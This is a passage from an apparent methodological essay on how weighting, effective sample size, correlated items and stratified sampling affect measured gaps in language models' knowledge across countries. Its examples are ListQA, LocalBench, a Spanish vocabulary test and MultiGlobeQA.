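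Future studies could make grades from different countries more comparable by having every expert grade the same extra answers, perhaps about an invented country described in a page of background facts. If the Mexican expert graded these half a point lower than the British expert, the researchers could adjust the other grades. This would work only if the experts were as strict about the invented country as about their own, which is doubtful because people notice more omissions in a subject they know well. Researchers could also ask experts who know two countries to grade answers about both. For AI governance, a lawyer who has practised in Kenya and Britain could grade answers about both countries' data protection authorities, judging each by what a client would need to know.

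## How the choice of weights and units changes the measured gap

Comparing what a model knows about rich and poor countries requires averaging many answers, and the average depends on how much each answer counts. Suppose a model correctly answers half the questions about each rich country in a test. The test also covers two poor countries. One has a billion people, and the model correctly answers 55 percent of the 300 questions about it. The other has a million people, and the model correctly answers 15 percent of the 100 questions about it.

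| What counts equally | Weight of the large country | Score, poor group | Rich minus poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question | 75% | 45% | +5 points |
| Each country | 50% | 35% | +15 points |
| Each inhabitant | 99.9% | 55% | −5 points |

All three results are correct arithmetic on the same answers, so the tester has to choose the weights that suit the claim.

Counting each question equally measures performance on the test itself, but it weights each country by how many questions the tester happened to have about it. The June audit of AI governance pooled its answers this way, so countries with data on more indicators counted for more. Weighting countries equally suits a claim about the typical poor country, or a user such as a United Nations agency that deals with governments one at a time. It also gives tiny places a lot of influence. In WorldBench, Bermuda, with about 64,000 people,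 counted roughly as much towards the North American average as the United States.

Weighting by population suits a claim about how well a model serves people, if people everywhere ask about their own country equally often. They probably don't, so records of users' questions would give better weights. Population weights also give small countries almost no effect on the overall score. If the model's score on the small country in the example rose from 15 to 100 percent, the population-weighted score would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

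### A benchmark mostly about the United States

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of facts from Wikipedia tables, such as the large sports arenas that opened in California between 2017 and 2024. The score, called F1, combines the share of the model's list that is right with the share of the correct list that the model found. One model named all four Academy Awards won by *All Quiet on the Western Front* but added a fifth that the film did not win. Its two shares were 0.8 and 1, which gives

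F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 1 ÷ (0.8 + 1) ≈ 0.89

Without extended reasoning, the best model scored 36.5 percent overall. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6 to 84.7 percent when it received the Wikipedia page containing the answer, so most errors were failures of recall.

The overall score is mainly a score for the United States, which supplies 78 percent of the questions. That is a larger share than the 68 percent of participants that the United States supplied in Arnett's count of psychology studies. The published counts by country add up as follows:

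| Continent | Questions | Share of all questions | Share without North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America (all United States) | 7,049 | 77.9% | – |
| Europe | 739 | 8.2% | 37.0% |
| Asia | 653 | 7.2% | 32.7% |
| Africa | 285 | 3.2% | 14.3% |
| South America | 180 | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| Australasia | 139 | 1.5% | 7.0% |

Across model families, scores were highest for South America, North America and Europe, and lowest for Africa and Asia. The overall score barely reflects these differences. If a model's score on Africa fell from 30 percent to zero, its overall score would fall by less than one point.

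Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also recalculated each continent's contribution without North America, which left Europe and Asia with about 70 percent of the weight. They call the difference between Europe and Africa the dominant signal in this version, but Africa still has only a seventh of the weight, so readers can learn little about Africa even from the recalculated total.

Giving every continent a sixth of the weight would solve that problem, but Africa's score would still depend mostly on South Africa and Egypt, which supply 240 of the 285 African questions. Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, has three. An analyst could give each of the 13 African countries in the test equal weight, but then the single question about Uganda would count as much as all 120 about Egypt.

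Statisticians measure what such weighting costs with the effective sample size, the number of independent, equally weighted questions that would give an equally precise average. If the weights add up to 1,

effective sample size = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared weights of the questions)

Weighting the 13 countries equally makes the estimate from the 284 country-specific African questions only about as precise as one from 45 equally weighted questions. Weighting by population would make it even less precise, because Nigeria, which has only three questions, would get the largest weight.

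The order of the continents is also hard to interpret. Every question is in English, so the gaps reflect both what a model knows about a region and how much people have written about it in English, as Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge. The annotators chose tables on popular subjects, mostly sport, entertainment, politics and film, and did not ask matched questions about each country. Outside the United States, most models scored highest on South America, which does not fit a simple division between rich and poor regions. The high scores may partly reflect which tables the annotators picked for Brazil, the subject of two-thirds of the South American questions.

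### What a country average hides

Even a well-weighted comparison of countries treats each country as a single unit. A model may correctly answer questions about a country's national statistics and main laws but almost none about most places inside it.

LocalBench, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, has 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, the units of local government into which most states are divided. Of these questions, 6,120 come from official statistics, 4,000 from local discussion forums on Reddit, and 4,662 from local newspapers. For the official statistics, the researchers sampled 60 urban, 60 suburban and 60 rural counties and used the same 34 indicators for each, such as average commuting time and the number of public libraries.

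The best results given earlier both came from models with web search. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.8 percent on narrative questions, which concern things like local programmes and events, and GPT-4.1 scored 15.5 percent on numerical questions. Without search, the best scores were 52.5 and 12.8 percent, respectively. But search lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on narrative questions from 47.0 to 35.6 percent.

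Part of the difference between the two kinds of question comes from how the answers were marked. A number had to be within 2 percent of the official figure, while another language model judged the narrative answers. Even so, 12.8 percent is very low for a country that usually ranks near the top of international comparisons. To measure how much accuracy falls between the national and local levels, a tester would have to ask the same model for the same statistic at both levels and mark the answers by the same rule.

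Weights also matter within a country. About 55 percent of the LocalBench questions drawn from forums and newspapers come from urban counties. These counties make up a little over a third of American counties but hold about 86 percent of the population, so their share of the questions is too high if every county counts equally and too low if every resident does. Gao and colleagues report accuracy for all counties together, so their results don't show whether models do worse on rural ones.

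The sample of statistics is balanced between urban, suburban and rural counties, but it comes only from the 681 counties, out of more than 3,100, that have complete data on all 34 indicators. If models are less accurate about counties with incomplete data, the sample overstates their accuracy across all counties.

### A vocabulary test in 21 countries

A country can also be too large a unit for defining correct answers. Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, asked ten models which words people use in each country. A car, for example, is usually a *coche* in Spain and a *carro* in much of Latin America. The correct answers come from a database in which local linguists marked each word, once per country, as predominant or not. A word common in northern Mexico but rare in the capital therefore gets a single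 label for all of Mexico.

In the yes-or-no version of the test, the models answered 484 questions per country, half of which had the correct answer "yes". In the multiple-choice version, they had to pick all the predominant words from a list, and the score measured how much their choices overlapped with the correct ones, corrected for chance. Eight of the ten models scored highest on Spain in the yes-or-no version, and nine did in the multiple-choice version. All ten scored lowest on Chile in the multiple-choice version.

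These results support the claim that models know the vocabulary of Spain best, but the ranking of the other countries is less stable. Averaged over the models, Equatorial Guinea came last in the yes-or-no version and third in the multiple-choice version. This average reflects a choice to weight every model equally, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered "no" to nearly everything in the yes-or-no version. That version gives credit only for words that a model correctly accepts, so Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero for 15 countries.

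Asking the same number of questions about each country makes the countries easy to compare, but it also gives Equatorial Guinea, with fewer than two million people, as much weight in the total as Mexico, with about 130 million. In the yes-or-no version, Colombia and Mexico came just behind Spain, so weighting Latin America by population would probably narrow Spain's lead, even though the models' answers would be the same.

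### Questions and countries that are not independent

The 21 countries share many words, so a model that has learned only Spain's usage will also be right wherever people use the same word. This may be why multiple-choice scores tended to be lower for countries whose vocabulary differs more from Spain's. Because a single word can earn a model points in a dozen countries, agreement among those countries is weaker evidence than a dozen separate findings.

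Countries may not be independent data points, a difficulty anthropologists call Galton's problem. In the 1880s, Francis Galton objected to a comparison of customs across many societies because some of them might have inherited or borrowed the customs from a common source. Neighbouring countries also often share a language and a legal tradition and have similar statistics, and the same newspapers and international organisations may write about them. A model that has learned little about one country in the Sahel has probably learned little about its neighbours.

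Questions can be related too. If twenty come from one table that a model never saw in training, it will probably miss most of them, while another table might give it twenty correct answers. A standard formula from survey research estimates how much information remains:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of items, m is the number from each source, and r is the correlation between the results on two items from the same source. If r is 0, the items are independent and the effective sample size is n. If r is 1, the model gets all the items from a source right or all of them wrong, and the effective sample size is the number of sources. With 100 items, 20 from each source, and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 100 ÷ 6.7, or about 15. For a score near 50 percent, the margin of error is then about 25 percentage points, compared with 10 for 100 independent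 items.

Adding more items from the same sources hardly helps, as the formula shows for a correlation of 0.3:

| Items | Sources | Items per source | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 200 | 5 | 40 | 16 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 77 |

ListQA is fairly safe in this respect because its questions come from 3,765 tables, more than half of which supplied only one question, though one supplied 28. Tests that depend on a few large databases or reports, like the single survey behind most of the Nigerian items in NaijaFacts, are affected much more. Testers can estimate the correlation by comparing how much accuracy varies between sources with how much it varies within them.

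The same formula gives a rough idea of the problem for countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 48 countries fall into eight groups of six neighbours, and that neighbours' scores have a correlation of 0.4. The 48 countries carry as much information as 48 ÷ 3, or 16, independent ones. An analyst who treats all 48 as independent will report a margin of error that is too small by a factor of about 1.7.

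Gao and colleagues checked for such clustering with Moran's I, which is close to zero when nearby places are no more alike than distant ones. They got −0.003 and report it as evidence that their dataset is geographically diverse, but this does not show whether the models' errors cluster. For the margin of error, one would apply the same statistic to each model's accuracy by county.

All this matters only for claims that go beyond the test's own items, to other tables, other indicators or other countries.

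Dependence can also make a comparison more precise. When a tester asks matched questions about two countries, a question that is hard when asked about one is often hard when asked about the other, so subtracting one score from the other largely cancels the effect of difficulty. If the results for the two countries vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the difference between the scores has half the variance it would have if the results were uncorrelated.

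### What stratified sampling solves

A tester can prevent one country or region from dominating a test by deciding in advance how many questions each group, or stratum, should receive. This is called stratified sampling. Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) used it in *MultiGlobeQA* for 46,060 questions about distances, directions, borders and other spatial relations in 201 countries and territories. They formed 12 strata by combining the World Bank's four income groups with three levels of population density. For each type of question and each source of map data, they drew up to 30 examples per stratum.

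Low-income countries received 18 percent of the questions and high-income countries 40 percent. This split is far more even than in ListQA, where all of Africa has 3 percent, and it leaves more than 8,000 questions for estimating accuracy on low-income countries. But the source data still limit how many questions each stratum can have. Thinly populated areas of low-income countries provided 502, compared with 6,713 from densely populated areas of high-income countries.

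Income groups can differ in their mix of question types even when the number of questions is controlled. High-income areas have more detailed maps, so they received more of the hardest types, which would make models look worse on rich countries. Böckling and colleagues corrected for this by calculating accuracy for each question type within each income group, then averaging the types in the same proportions for every group.

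After this correction, all four models still did better on high-income countries when answering from memory, by 1.1 to 3.1 points on the full set of questions. These gaps are hard to compare with those in other tests because accuracy was very low everywhere. On a subset of the questions, the models scored between 2.0 and 22.7 percent, below the 28.8 percent they would have scored by always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question.

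The gap also reflects more than missing knowledge. When models received the relevant facts and tools for calculation, the income gap on the subset was 4.4 to 9.0 points, wider than when they answered from memory. The supplied material contained about twice as many facts for high-income questions, so the models may have had more useful information for those questions.

A second comparison, by population density, shows how related results can mislead. On the subset of about 5,000 questions, scores were higher for densely populated areas in all twelve combinations of four models and three test conditions. On the full set of about 41,500 questions, answered from memory, the difference was at most 0.2 points for three of the models and 1.1 for the fourth. The twelve earlier results all came from the same questions, so they shared whatever was unusual about that subset.

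Stratifying by income and density does not account for clustering by question type. The benchmark has 65 main question templates, averaging about 700 questions each, and accuracy varies greatly between templates. Even if results within a template had a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size for a claim about spatial questions in general would be about 640. The reduction in effective sample size is smaller for the income gap because the income groups share many of the templates.

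Stratification does not correct the sampling frame. Böckling and colleagues note that the pool of mapped places is still denser in rich regions, and unmapped places cannot enter any stratum. A stratified governance benchmark built from a database with empty cells would have the same limitation.

Stratification also leaves the choice of weights open, but it makes that choice easier to examine. With enough questions in each group, a tester can publish accuracy by country and by kind of question, and readers can then calculate the gap with equal weight for each question, each country or each inhabitant. The weights matter little if the three results agree, but a single figure for the gap would mislead if they differ as much as in the two-country example.
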